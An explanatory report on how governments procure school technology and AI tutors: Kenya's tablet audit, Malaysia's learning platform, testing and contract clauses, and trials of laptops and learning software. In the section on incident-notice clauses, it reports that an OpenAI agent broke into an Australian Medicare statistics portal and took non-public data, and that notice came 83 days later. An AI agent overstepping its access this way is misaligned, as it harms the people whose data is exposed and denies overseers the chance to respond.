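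When Uhuru Kenyatta ran for president of Kenya in 2013, he promised laptops for children starting primary school. The following year the education ministry awarded a contract worth over Sh24 billion to an Indian company, Olive Telecommunications. Losing bidders complained, and the public procurement review board annulled the award before any devices had reached schools. The government started again with tablets, under the ICT ministry, and divided the work between two groups, each pairing a Kenyan university with foreign manufacturers. The dispute delayed the programme by about two years and embarrassed the president, but the complaints procedure worked as intended.

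The scheme became the Digital Literacy Programme, run by a state agency, the ICT Authority (ICTA). In ICTA's *Digital Literacy Programme*, the agency reports that 1,169,000 devices were delivered to 21,638 primary schools, or 99.6 per cent of them. Nearly 1.08 million were for pupils, about 50 per school. Each school also got a projector, a router with lessons stored on it and usually two devices for teachers. The agency lists 96,633 people trained, mostly teachers, though some may have attended more than one course.

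Its table of counties lists 738 schools with devices in Kisii, which has only 697 schools. In neighbouring Nyamira, it lists devices in 365 of 407 schools but a completion rate of 100 per cent. The agency probably listed about 40 Nyamira schools under Kisii, and something similar seems to have happened between Isiolo and Marsabit, which also border each other. These small clerical errors hardly change the national total, but an inspector looking for a particular school's tablets would need a more accurate list. The figures also count only installation, so the ministry cannot use them to check whether a tablet works or whether anyone uses it.

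Kenya spent about Sh603 million on tablets for a trial run of the programme. A committee inspected them only after the supplier had delivered and commissioned them, and found factory defects in every one. The supplier was supposed to replace them, but auditors who checked in March 2018 found no evidence that it had, according to Nation's *Audit raises eyebrows on Sh16 billion for tablets*. An editorial in Business Daily complained that the audit did not identify the suppliers. The committee did its job well but too late, because an inspection report gives a supplier little reason to replace faulty devices once the ministry has taken delivery and committed the money.

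The defective tablets were a small part of a larger finding by Edward Ouko, then Kenya's Auditor-General, that the ICT ministry could not account for Sh16.3 billion of the programme's spending. Of this, Sh15.2 billion was paid for tablets up to June 2017. For those payments the ministry produced nine letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay a supplier who presents agreed documents, usually shipping papers. It produced no payment vouchers, which are the ministry's own records of who approved a payment and for what. The ministry also lacked papers for about Sh290 million in running costs and some smaller sums.

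Because the vouchers were missing, Ouko could not confirm that the ministry had paid the right price for the right number of tablets. This does not prove theft, and over a million devices did reach schools. Kenya's auditors were checking in March 2018, eight to nine months after the financial year in question ended, which is normal for a public audit. Auditors can only work from the records officials have kept, so a ministry has to decide which records to keep when it signs the contract.

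### Malaysia's learning platform

A platform is harder to inspect than a tablet, because a supplier can provide everything in the contract without anyone using it. In 2011 Malaysia's education ministry chose YTL Communications, a local telecoms company, for 1BestariNet, a project to connect about 10,000 schools to the internet and give pupils, teachers and parents accounts on an online learning platform called Frog VLE. The ministry expected to spend about RM4 billion over 15 years.

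Malaysia's Auditor-General examined the first phase in a report on 2013 and found that fewer than 5 per cent of pupils, teachers or parents were using the platform. The ministry had bought connections and accounts. A supplier can deliver both in full while lessons continue unchanged, so an inspection that counts them will not detect low use. The project ended in 2019, long before the 15 years were up. The auditors found the low use within a few years, which shows that a simple count of active users can be useful when somebody outside the project asks for it.

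### What changes when the product is an AI service

A ministry that buys an AI tutor goes through the same four steps, but no equipment is delivered. The specification can go wrong as it did in Indonesia. If officials require a particular company's model by name, they have chosen the supplier before the tender starts. They can instead require the tutor to explain fractions to a ten-year-old in the language of instruction, follow the national curriculum, refuse to write a pupil's essay, and keep working on a school's actual connection. The last requirement matters as much as it did for the Chromebooks.

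Many current national agreements skip this step. When a company offers a free package, such as those El Salvador and Kazakhstan accepted, there may be no tender and therefore no specification to judge the product against. A ministry can still write one, and two or three pages listing what the tutor must do would be enough to test the product and compare it with a rival's.

When awarding the contract, officials can give every bidder the same questions, in pupils' own words, and have teachers mark the answers without knowing which company's model produced them. This is easier to do fairly than comparing laptops from brochures. The ministry has to keep the questions secret and use new ones for each tender, or a supplier could adjust its model to them.

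Acceptance changes most. The inspectors in Kenya could open a box, try a tablet and find a fault, and a tablet that worked that day would probably work the next. A chatbot may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so an inspector has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose that the tutor makes a serious mistake, such as teaching a false method, in a share p of its answers. The chance that n separate test questions reveal no mistake is

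(1 − p)ⁿ

A ministry that marks n answers and finds no serious mistake can be fairly confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below roughly 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of finding none would be below about 5 per cent. For 300 answers, the limit is about 1 per cent.

If a million pupils each ask one question a day, a serious-mistake rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 serious mistakes daily. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the ministry would need 30,000 marked answers without a serious mistake. If a teacher takes three minutes over each, that is 1,500 hours, or about a month's work for ten teachers. Most ministries, even weak ones, could afford this, and it would cost a tiny fraction of a national rollout. It is harder to find test questions that resemble what pupils will ask, including those from pupils trying to get their homework done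 for them. If the test questions are politer and clearer than real ones, the true failure rate may be much higher than the test suggests.

The test results also apply only to the model that was tested, so the ministry has to repeat at least part of the test after each change of model. It will know when to do so only if the contract obliges the supplier to announce changes. The ministry should also test before it pays or, when the product is free, before it lets the supplier into every school. A company that gives its product away wants access to pupils, so a ministry that opens 50 schools first, and the rest only after the tutor has passed, can still withhold access to the other schools if the answers are bad.

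To audit an AI tutor, the ministry needs records that it would never have kept for a laptop. An auditor can still inspect a broken tablet two years later, but cannot test a model that the supplier has since withdrawn. The ministry therefore has to save the test questions, the answers, the teachers' marks and the exact version of the model on the day it accepts the service. It also needs usage data that an auditor can check. The supplier runs the servers and holds the logs, so unless the ministry has secured its own copy, the auditor will have to ask the company selling the tutor whether pupils use it.

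## How a contract comes to do the work of a regulator

A company that runs an AI tutor in a country with a working data protection office has to satisfy that office, whatever the education ministry has signed. Without such an office, the company's agreement with the ministry may be the only set of rules that anyone can hold it to. The agreement is then a de facto regulator, meaning whatever constrains a company in practice when nobody enforces the law.

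1. A law constrains a company only if somebody enforces it.
2. Many states have AI policies or data laws that nobody enforces.
3. A company needs the ministry's agreement to put its product into public schools.
4. The terms that the ministry attaches to its agreement are therefore the rules that the company has most reason to follow.

### Rules without enforcers

Enforcement takes staff and money, and even rich governments fall behind on it. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, give the European Union as an example. An office of about 140 people supports its AI Act. The Act gave member states until August 2025 to make a series of preparations, but only eight of the 27 had named their enforcement bodies.

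Chowdhury and Das, former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI at the University of Melbourne, compared the AI policies of several developing countries with the offices that are supposed to carry them out. Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026, and the promised Responsible AI Office does not exist. Rwanda approved a policy in April 2023 that would cost $76.5 million over five years, and had raised $1.2 million that year, less than 2 per cent of the total. Indonesia has yet to set up the ethics council it planned in 2020. Bangladesh's new policy proposes seven regulatory bodies. Chowdhury and Das expect one of them, a data governance authority, to open with about a dozen officials from the ICT ministry, most of whom have no background in machine learning.

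Despite the article's title, most of these documents are policies and strategies, which would not bind companies even if they were fully staffed. Chowdhury and Das also chose their countries, so their examples cannot show how common the problem is. They cite a wider comparison, the AGILE Index of 40 countries, in which middle-income countries are more than 40 percentage points behind high-income ones in their ability to implement AI regulation. *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), a study for Colombia's procurement agency, found that Latin America generally has no binding rules made for public purchases of AI. Governments there rely on ordinary procurement law, plus guides, ethical frameworks and pilot projects.

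### Why the ministry's terms can bite

Pupils can already use chatbots on their own phones, but a ministry can offer an AI company trained teachers, a place in the timetable, official accounts and perhaps a million pupils at once. A company that wants these has a reason to accept conditions, and Estonia used this leverage to get its suppliers to adapt their products. But the conditions apply only to the official version, so they don't cover a pupil who asks an ordinary chatbot for an essay at home.

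A contract needs enforcing, as a law does, but a ministry can enforce it without a regulator or a court. It can stop paying, or stop opening schools to the product. This works only while the company still wants something from the ministry. A ministry that opens every school on the day it signs loses this leverage, much as Kenya did by inspecting its trial tablets only after delivery.

Public bodies already rely mainly on procurement to define what a system must do and to govern how suppliers behave, according to *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026). How well they do this is disputed.

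### The "regulatory hallucination"

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, thinks using contracts to regulate AI is a mistake. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he calls the idea a "regulatory hallucination", comparing it to a chatbot's plausible but wrong answer. He wrote mainly about the United Kingdom, where national policy expects public bodies to buy AI "confidently and responsibly". Orla Lynskey, who reviewed the article for the law site Jotwell, explains that he disputes two assumptions.

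Using a contract to regulate AI relies on the purchasing office to restrain both the company selling the system and the department that wants it, but the office normally works for that department. In an education ministry, it reports to the minister, who may already have announced the deal. In a clear example, the Indonesian judges found that the minister there had removed officials who opposed the Chromebook. Most procurement rules also apply only before the contract starts, and after that the department and the company decide between themselves how to use the system.

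The other assumption is that the government makes the rules and the company follows them. A contract may require an AI system to be fair, safe and open to challenge, but somebody has to turn these words into technical measures. When a government has no detailed guidance of its own, the company does this, using industry standards where they exist and otherwise its own preferences. Sanchez-Graells calls this "regulatory tunnelling". For example, if a ministry requires an AI tutor to be "suitable for children" but cannot say how it should respond to a nine-year-old who asks about suicide, the company will decide.

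The Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* makes the same case by comparing AI with toys. Schools can buy toys safely because somebody else has set standards for the paint, tested it and marked the box. A laboratory can test paint without knowing which toy it will go on, but the dangers of an AI system depend on how people use it, and the methods for auditing one are still unsettled. Expecting each buyer to work this out is like expecting a school to run a toy laboratory. Buyers lack the skill and are not in a regulator's position, and companies will gladly supply the missing standards themselves.

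This last danger, which lawyers call capture, is already visible in AI policy. According to Chowdhury and Das, Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy was guided by a Google report recommending that governments adopt cloud services first, and Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. But because Google was influencing a national strategy rather than a purchase, moving the rules from a contract to a regulator would not remove the problem.

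Sanchez-Graells would replace regulation by contract with an independent regulator that has its own technical staff, sets binding requirements and authorises each public use of AI. That would be better than a contract, but a state that cannot open a Responsible AI Office is unlikely to set up such a regulator soon, and its schools will be using some form of AI in the meantime. He would reply that governments should then slow down, which is often right for a national rollout.

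His objection is much more damaging to some clauses than to others. Three officials in a small ministry can judge whether a notice arrived within three days, but not whether a supplier has made its model "fair", so the supplier will decide what a clause requiring fairness means. A contract can therefore do part of a regulator's work if the ministry limits it to things its own staff can check.

### Standard clauses, central buyers and Chile's experiment

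Governments have tried to make up for buyers' lack of skill by having a few experts write clauses for everyone to use. The European Union published model clauses for AI purchases in 2025, with obligations that vary with risk. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, offers an addendum that requires a vendor to plan for incidents, fix them and let the buyer monitor performance. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), based on interviews with employees in seven cities, found that most did not plan to adopt such documents whole and picked the items that mattered most to them.

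Chile went further and made its clauses compulsory from December 2022. Public bodies buying AI or data science projects had to use a standard bidding template, under which bidders had to document risks, check their data and models for bias, and explain how the models worked. ChileCompra, the state's purchasing agency, wrote the clauses with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and support from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm, according to OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*.

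Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples*, followed one agency that rules on medical leave claims and had about 80 people to handle some 200,000 claims a year. Rodrigo Moya, who ran its AI projects, thought the template had made suppliers analyse the effects of their systems, led colleagues in finance to take bias and transparency seriously, and made him find time for both. He also thought it gave too much weight to price and too little to a supplier's experience, and offered no guidance on how people and the model should share decisions.

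This is one official's account of two projects. The agency also had help that most buyers lack: the university laboratory that supports the ethical algorithms programme joined the weekly project meetings and helped evaluate the models. ChileCompra withdrew the template in December 2023, about a year after introducing it, to adjust the terms to a new procurement law, and published non-binding guidance. It did not have to show that the clauses had failed. Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, an entry in a repository of such instruments, lists the terms as no longer in force.

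A central purchasing body, such as ChileCompra or Colombia's agency, can pool the few specialists a state has. It can also at least partly answer the objection about independence, because its officials do not report to the minister who wants the product. But it can supervise only the purchases it sees. By the Colombian agency's own figures, only about 40 per cent of the country's public contracting, by value, goes through electronic platforms. In 2025 Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman also issued a joint directive that requires specific clauses in contracts involving algorithms.

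The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reported in May 2025 on how states and companies acquire AI. According to Sanchez-Graells's summary, *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, the group found that states mostly buy AI without adequate safeguards, know less about it than the sellers do, and give purchasing staff little time to question sellers' claims. It recommends guidance and training for those staff, public registers of the AI systems in use, and independent oversight. So it thinks buyers can improve but does not want to rely on them alone. Sanchez-Graells goes further, arguing that governments should slow down while they build the missing institutions. He also considers the European model clauses inadequate, and points out that even the British government's own auditors found too few people with digital commercial skills.

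### Agreements that no purchasing rule covers

Standard clauses, central buyers and training all depend on a purchase. A free service or a memorandum of cooperation may involve no tender, bidders or purchasing office, in which case none of the purchasing rules apply.

The American interviews show how AI gets into city government without review. City employees can usually spend small sums without a tender, because their rules use price as a measure of risk. Free chatbots, cheap subscriptions and donated systems all fall under the limit. The city then accepts the vendor's terms of use as they stand, and sometimes its technology department does not know that the product is in use. Palantir, an American data company, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans as philanthropy. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that predicts which students are at risk, likewise lists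 small purchases, subscriptions and donations as ways AI gets into public institutions without review.

Even a proper contract can have bad terms if the vendor drafted it and nobody read it closely. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that the contract allowed it five support calls. Cities seldom renegotiated, and several employees regretted the terms only after the system had caused harm.

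National AI agreements are far bigger than a city's free chatbot, but they can have the same gap. El Salvador's agreement with xAI came with no published contract or data terms, and Kazakhstan's with OpenAI began as a memorandum.

A government could close the gap by basing its rule on the number of pupils instead of the price. Any product that, say, a thousand or more pupils will use would need a written agreement with the standard clauses, whatever its price. One of the American cities already does something similar by requiring a contract and a defined scope of work even for donations.

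### What happened to children's data during school closures

Governments have already adopted free school software in a hurry on a large scale. When COVID-19 closed schools, education ministries told pupils to use particular websites and apps, most of which companies offered at no direct cost. *Governments Harm Children's Rights in Online Learning* (2022), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, reviews the products endorsed by 49 governments, including those of most of the world's populous countries. Between March and August 2021, its researchers analysed each product's tracking technologies, and then traced which companies received the data.

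Human Rights Watch (2022) published its final count two months after the original report. It covers 163 products: 39 apps, 90 websites and 34 available as both (Human Rights Watch, *Explore the data*). Of these, 145 (89 per cent) surveilled children or could do so, often outside school hours. Most of the products sent children's data to advertising technology companies or gave those companies access to it. Every government in the study except Morocco's had endorsed at least one product that put children's rights at risk, and few had checked the products first.

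The 89 per cent includes products that had the capacity to track children but may not have done so. Each product was also analysed on a single date and might have behaved differently a month later. Human Rights Watch sent its findings to the companies and governments concerned, and received replies from 48 of the 95 education companies, 78 of the 196 advertising companies and 10 of the 49 governments. Some education companies denied collecting children's data or said that their product was not for children. The advertising companies said that they had not known and that their clients were responsible. Even if the true share of offending products were half the reported share, a ministry that endorsed several products without checking them would probably have endorsed an offending one.

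Contracts with companies would have prevented only part of this, because 42 governments built their own learning products, and 39 of those governments built ones that risked or infringed children's rights. Stopping a ministry from collecting too much data itself takes a data law and an office willing to apply it to the state. After the review, the education departments of New South Wales and Victoria, in Australia, promised to investigate the software they used (iTnews, *Edtech vendors invaded student privacy*), but most low-capacity states have nobody who could do the same.

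Parents' consent would not have helped much either, because most of the tracking was secret and a family that found out could usually refuse only by giving up on school. Limiting what a product collects is therefore safer than relying on anyone's consent.

An AI tutor makes this more serious because it records what a child writes, whereas a tracker records which pages the child visits. That writing includes wrong answers, worries about an exam and, eventually, details about home. The company can also put the data to a new use by training later models on pupils' conversations.

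### A contract for an AI tutor, clause by clause

Suppose a small education ministry, with three officials managing all its school technology, is about to sign a contract for an AI tutor that 200,000 pupils will use. The officials cannot inspect the supplier's servers or the model, but they have phones, a spreadsheet and some teachers who will help. Six clauses in the contract would cover most of what they need.

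The clause on evidence of learning should require the supplier to hand over every study it has of what pupils learned with the tutor. For each study, the supplier should give the model version, the number and age of the pupils, the comparison group and the result. Companies rarely volunteer such details. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms in which vendors described their AI systems to American public bodies for the GovAI Coalition. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

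Those forms were voluntary and often public, so vendors had reason to worry about what competitors would read. A compulsory clause with a confidential annex would probably get them to disclose more. One official can check in an afternoon whether a supplier has provided each required item. Officials may not be able to tell a good study from a poor one, but they can see when a supplier has none, and the minister should know this before the announcement. The same clause should let the ministry publish its own results without the supplier's permission.

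The contract should let the supplier use pupils' conversations only to run the tutor, not for advertising, sale or training other models. It should also name every other company that will receive the data and set a date for deleting it. The ministry can give each pupil a code and keep the list of names from the supplier. Children will still type their own names, and some will type other personal details.

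The officials can repeat a simple version of what Human Rights Watch did. An ordinary web browser can list every outside address that a page contacts. If they open the tutor on a school computer and find an advertising company on the list, they have proof that the supplier has broken the contract. They cannot check what happens on the supplier's own servers, such as whether it trains a model on the conversations. There they have to rely on the supplier's promise, though a company risks more by breaking a signed contract than by doing the same thing without one.

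The contract also needs a clause on changes to the model, so that the ministry knows when to repeat its acceptance test. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in public spaces, recommends that contracts treat a model as infrastructure, with numbered versions, periodic reviews and conditions for switching it off. For an AI tutor in schools, the contract could require the supplier to give 30 days' written notice of any change, keep the old version running until the ministry has tested the new one, and change nothing in the weeks before national exams.

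The ministry can catch an unannounced change by putting the same 300 questions to the tutor every month and having teachers count the serious mistakes. Suppose that the count rises from 6 to 15, or from 2 to 5 per cent. If the tutor had not changed, the standard error of the difference between the two months would be

√(2 × 0.035 × 0.965 / 300) ≈ 0.015

where 0.035 is the average of the two rates. The rise of 0.03 is twice that, and chance alone would produce so large a difference about one time in twenty. That is not proof, but it is enough to justify a letter to the supplier and a second test.

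Incident notice means telling the ministry quickly when something goes wrong, such as a leak of pupils' data or dangerous advice to a child. A recent case in Australia shows what can happen without it. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had been researching medical spending and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence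 that the agent had accessed patients' records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable".

The agent was an internal OpenAI system, not a service Australia had bought, so an ordinary supply contract would not have covered it. The clause should therefore cover anything the supplier's systems do to the ministry's systems, not only what the tutor does. A requirement to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks. But nearly eight weeks had already passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, so the clause should also require the supplier to review its logs regularly.

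The clause should give the name and phone number of a person at each end, since a notice sent to a shared inbox may go unread over a weekend. Once a term, the officials can ask the supplier to send a practice notice and time how long it takes to reach someone who could switch the tutor off. They can also ask teachers to report bad answers to a single phone number. If teachers have reported forty in a term and the supplier none, the officials know that the clause isn't working.

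An audit access clause lets the ministry, the state auditor and a university of the ministry's choice see the tutor's records. Without it, the supplier can withhold them as trade secrets. In El Salvador, where the AI agency has no power to order outside audits, a contract could secure the company's consent to them in advance. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) recommends that public contracts, including school contracts, require audit logs wherever the AI's output has serious consequences, and specify who is responsible for errors.

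Without any technical skill, the officials can check whether the supplier's logs are complete. Over a month they log in as pupils, ask 30 questions that no child would ask, and note the date of each. They then request the logs for those days and check that all 30 questions appear. If the logs were missing one conversation in ten at random, the chance of finding all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Judging the model or the security of the servers takes outside specialists, whom a small ministry may be able to afford only once every few years.

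The exit clause is the easiest to leave out, because nobody wants to discuss the end of a contract while signing it. British government guidance on buying AI, which Bonilla Prieto and colleagues summarise, advises buyers to agree in advance what happens to the data and the model if the supplier leaves. For a free tutor, the contract should also state when the free period ends, what the service will cost afterwards, and that the company will not withdraw it in the middle of a school year. The ministry should check in the first term whether it can leave, rather than wait until the last year. Officials can ask for a full copy of the pupils' records, open it in a spreadsheet, and compare the entries for ten pupils with what their teachers see on the screen.

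## How devices in schools do or do not turn into learning

Whether pupils learn from devices depends on what happens in schools after delivery. They may learn nothing even if the ministry wrote a good specification, signed a strict contract and inspected every box.

### The chain from delivery to learning

Five things have to go right before a device raises test scores.

1. The device arrives at the school.
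2. It works on the day, which takes electricity, repairs and often an internet connection.
3. The teacher gets it out of the cupboard.
4. Pupils use it to study, not to play games.
5. They learn more from it than they would have learned in the lesson it replaced.

Modest losses at each step multiply. Suppose that a company has run a sound trial in which its maths software raised scores by 0.30 SD over a year. Every pupil in that trial had a working tablet and spent each session on the exercises. A ministry then buys the software for the whole country and does a fairly decent job. Tablets reach 95 per cent of schools, and 80 per cent of them work on any given day. Teachers hold 60 per cent of the planned sessions, and pupils spend half of each session on maths. The gain shrinks to

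0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.07 SD

These figures are invented, but no step in the example is a disaster, and more than three-quarters of the promised gain has gone.

That result applies to sessions held after school. If the sessions replace ordinary maths lessons, the ministry also has to subtract what those lessons would have taught:

net gain = d × w × s × (q × G − L)

Here d is the share of schools that receive tablets, w the share of tablets that work, s the share of planned sessions that teachers hold, and q the share of each session that pupils spend studying. G is the gain that the trial found, and L is what ordinary lessons would have added in the same hours. If L is 0.12 SD, the result is

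0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × (0.50 × 0.30 − 0.12) ≈ 0.014 SD

or about half a percentile. The formula subtracts the whole of L because a class loses its ordinary lesson as soon as it leaves for the computer room, whether or not the pupils then do any maths. If they studied for only 30 per cent of each session, the bracket would turn negative and scores would fall. Repairing more tablets or holding more sessions would then make them fall further.

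In practice, the schools with broken tablets are often the ones that hold few sessions. This overlap makes the national average somewhat higher than the formula gives, but most of the gain goes to schools that were already well run.

### One Laptop per Child in rural Peru

In rural Peru, the government delivered laptops to schools, but test scores did not rise. Cueto and colleagues found this in an unusually long randomised trial, using official records up to 2019 to follow schools that first received XO laptops in 2009.

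The trial began with 956 public primary schools in the poorest districts of each region, most of them so small that one teacher taught several grades. A lottery placed 567 in the laptop programme and 389 in a comparison group. The government then decided to give laptops to all 105 one-teacher schools, so the researchers dropped those. They also dropped 320 schools from an earlier study of the programme's first 15 months, because the government gave laptops to that study's comparison schools when it ended. Both exclusions covered laptop and comparison schools alike, so the remaining schools were still divided at random. That left 531 schools, 296 with the programme and 235 without.

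By the end of 2009 the programme schools had about one XO laptop per pupil. From 2011 the government also sent some laptops to the comparison schools, which had 0.4 per pupil by 2019. The programme schools' stock began to shrink in 2014 as machines broke or went missing. The gap narrowed but stayed large, and the researchers got the same results from the early years, when the gap was widest.

Peru tested second-graders nationally every year until 2016. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly at the 5 per cent level in any of the eight years after the laptops arrived, and the differences showed no trend. With all years combined, the estimates were slightly negative, and the researchers could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. Even a gain of 0.05 SD would move an average pupil only from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

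Those exams are an imperfect test of the laptops because second-graders had used an XO for two years at most, and by 2016 only 39 per cent of the schools still gave the exam, though the share was similar in both groups. But the researchers also found no gains on their own tests of fifth- and sixth-graders, or when they traced pupils to the national exams in fourth and eighth grade.

In the trial, about 87 per cent of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade each year, and the figure was one percentage point lower in the laptop schools. *One Laptop Per Child*, a 2025 column by the researchers, describes this difference as only just significant at the looser 10 per cent level after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The adjustment matters because the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance.

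The 2024 working paper and the final version, which appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in December 2025, differ mainly in how cautiously they interpret similar estimates. According to the working paper's abstract, laptop pupils were less likely to finish primary and secondary school on time. In the 2025 abstract, Cueto and colleagues report no significant effects on completing either. The working paper put the drop in on-time primary completion at 2.2 percentage points and the drop in on-time university applications at 2.3. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 and 2.2, and says that neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. The later reading is safer. It is fair to say that the laptops did not help pupils through school and may have held a few back.

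### What teachers and pupils did with the laptops

In November 2013 the researchers visited 140 of the schools, 70 from each group, to find out why the scores had not moved. The programme was supposed to give every teacher 40 hours of training, but four years after it began only about 63 per cent of teachers in the programme schools reported any training on the XO, compared with 28 per cent in the comparison schools. The training doesn't seem to have helped much, because teachers in the programme schools were no better than the others at using the XO, an ordinary computer or the internet.

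Teachers in the programme schools reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours reported in the comparison schools. The difference in maths lessons was even smaller. This comparison understates what a school with no laptops would gain, because by 2013 a comparison school was as likely as a programme school to own at least one XO laptop. The survey mostly compares schools that had a laptop for every child with schools that had a few to share. It suggests that the extra laptops, which were the expensive part of the programme, hardly changed lessons.

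The share of pupils who had used an XO laptop at home the day before the survey was 20 percentage points higher in the programme schools, although only about a fifth of pupils took theirs home. Use for entertainment rose by 14 points, mostly among children from poorer homes. Use for schoolwork rose by 10 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. Pupils got much better at operating the XO, by about 0.4 SD, and perhaps slightly better with ordinary computers, but not with the internet, which hardly any of their schools had. Their combined scores on tests of reasoning, vocabulary and memory were no better than those of pupils outside the programme.

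Knowing how to use an XO laptop is worth something to a child who has never touched a computer. But the XO had its own software and could not run Windows, so the skill was of limited use elsewhere, and teaching it was not the reason for buying 900,000 laptops.

### The same software after school and during lessons

Some programmes have produced large gains, and most of them supplied teaching software with the machines. Mindspark, from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests pupils to find the level they have reached, then sets questions at that level and adjusts them as the pupils answer. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial in Delhi that used a lottery to award free places in after-school centres, where pupils used the software with an instructor on hand. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher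 in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the losers.

Mindspark in Delhi produced one of the largest learning gains on record from so short a programme, but under favourable conditions. Only 314 pupils got places, all of them had asked to take part, and the centres did nothing else. The programme was a complement to school lessons, not a substitute for them, and the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra teaching. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of more hours of study.

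Ministries usually cannot pay for after-school centres, so they put software into the school day, where it takes the place of lessons. In 2008 the economist Leigh Linden compared both ways of using the same maths software in schools run by a charity in Gujarat, another Indian state. Pupils who used it in addition to their lessons gained, but those who left lessons to use it did much worse than if they had stayed in class. These were good schools, so the pupils gave up good teaching, which made L in the formula large.

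That result and others like it made substitution look like a mistake for some years. A trial in Brazil replaced one weekly maths period with Khan Academy, a free American library of lessons and exercises, and found no significant effect. In a Pakistani trial of video lessons, pupils gained where the programme also trained the teachers and lost ground where it did not.

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, then took Mindspark into ordinary government schools in Rajasthan. They randomly chose 40 of 80 schools to get a computer lab and an assistant, hired locally for about $150 a month to look after the machines and help pupils log in. The assistant did not teach. Every class spent three maths periods and three Hindi periods a week in the lab. These replaced about a quarter of the normal time for those subjects in the primary grades and up to half in the middle grades. Where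 there weren't enough laptops, two pupils shared one.

After 18 months, pupils in the lab schools were ahead of those in the comparison schools by 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi. Comparison pupils gained 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period, so the labs raised learning gains by about half in maths and two-thirds in Hindi. The trial covered about 6,500 pupils, far more than the Delhi trial, and included everyone in the class, not only the keen pupils.

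The schools had cut time from other subjects to make room for the labs, and in the middle grades the total time for maths and Hindi rose by about 25 per cent. Muralidharan and Singh tested whether this extra time explained part of the gain by looking only at grades where the total time matched that of a paired comparison school, and found almost the same effect.

The most likely reason that replacing lessons with software worked in Rajasthan but failed in Gujarat is that the Rajasthan pupils lost very little by missing ordinary lessons. The average eighth-grader there was working at a fourth-grade level in maths, and a single class could include pupils at every level from second grade to eighth. Teachers followed the eighth-grade textbook, which most of the class could not understand. The case for teaching software is therefore strongest where ordinary lessons are furthest from what pupils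 can do, and in many poor countries that gap is very wide. Software is easiest to install in a country's best schools, but those are the wrong schools in which to replace lessons with it.

The gains in Rajasthan did not carry over to official school exams, where the effect on marks was indistinguishable from zero in both fifth and eighth grade. The exams test the official syllabus, and more than 97 per cent of the maths questions that Mindspark set for eighth-graders were below eighth-grade level. A pupil who has moved from fourth-grade to sixth-grade maths has learned a great deal but may still fail the eighth-grade exam. A ministry that judges such a programme by exam results could cancel one that works, and parents in an exam-centred system such as Viet Nam's may object even sooner.

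### Somebody in the room

The assistants mattered more than their job description suggests. Observers found that teachers, who were supposed to supervise the labs, were there only about half the time, yet 90 per cent of the computers were in use for the right subject. In the third year, one assistant had to cover three or four schools because the funders and the state government wanted to save money, and use of the software fell to about half its earlier level. It recovered within a few months, after the people running the programme noticed the drop in the usage data and worked with the schools, but use over the whole year was about 15 per cent lower.

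The yearly gain also seems to have shrunk, from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in maths and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi, though differences of that size could be chance. Pupils learned about as much per hour as before but spent fewer hours on the software. Muralidharan and Singh recommend tracking logged time on the software as a cheap way to see whether a programme is weakening.

A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh isolated the effect of supervision. In 2022 the state's social welfare department had begun offering Khan Academy to pupils in 105 government boarding schools. It trained the maths teachers, set up a helpline and gave awards to the best schools. But only 44 per cent of the 27,309 registered pupils opened the site at all in the 2023–24 school year. Teachers had other programmes to run and little reason to think this one would help.

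Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, randomly assigned part-time assistants to 28 of 83 schools. All the schools kept the same software and timetable. The assistants made sure that two sessions a week took place, fixed logins, followed up on power cuts and stopped pupils from playing games. Over 31 weeks, the average pupil in schools with an assistant practised for about 47 minutes a week, compared with 7 minutes in the other schools.

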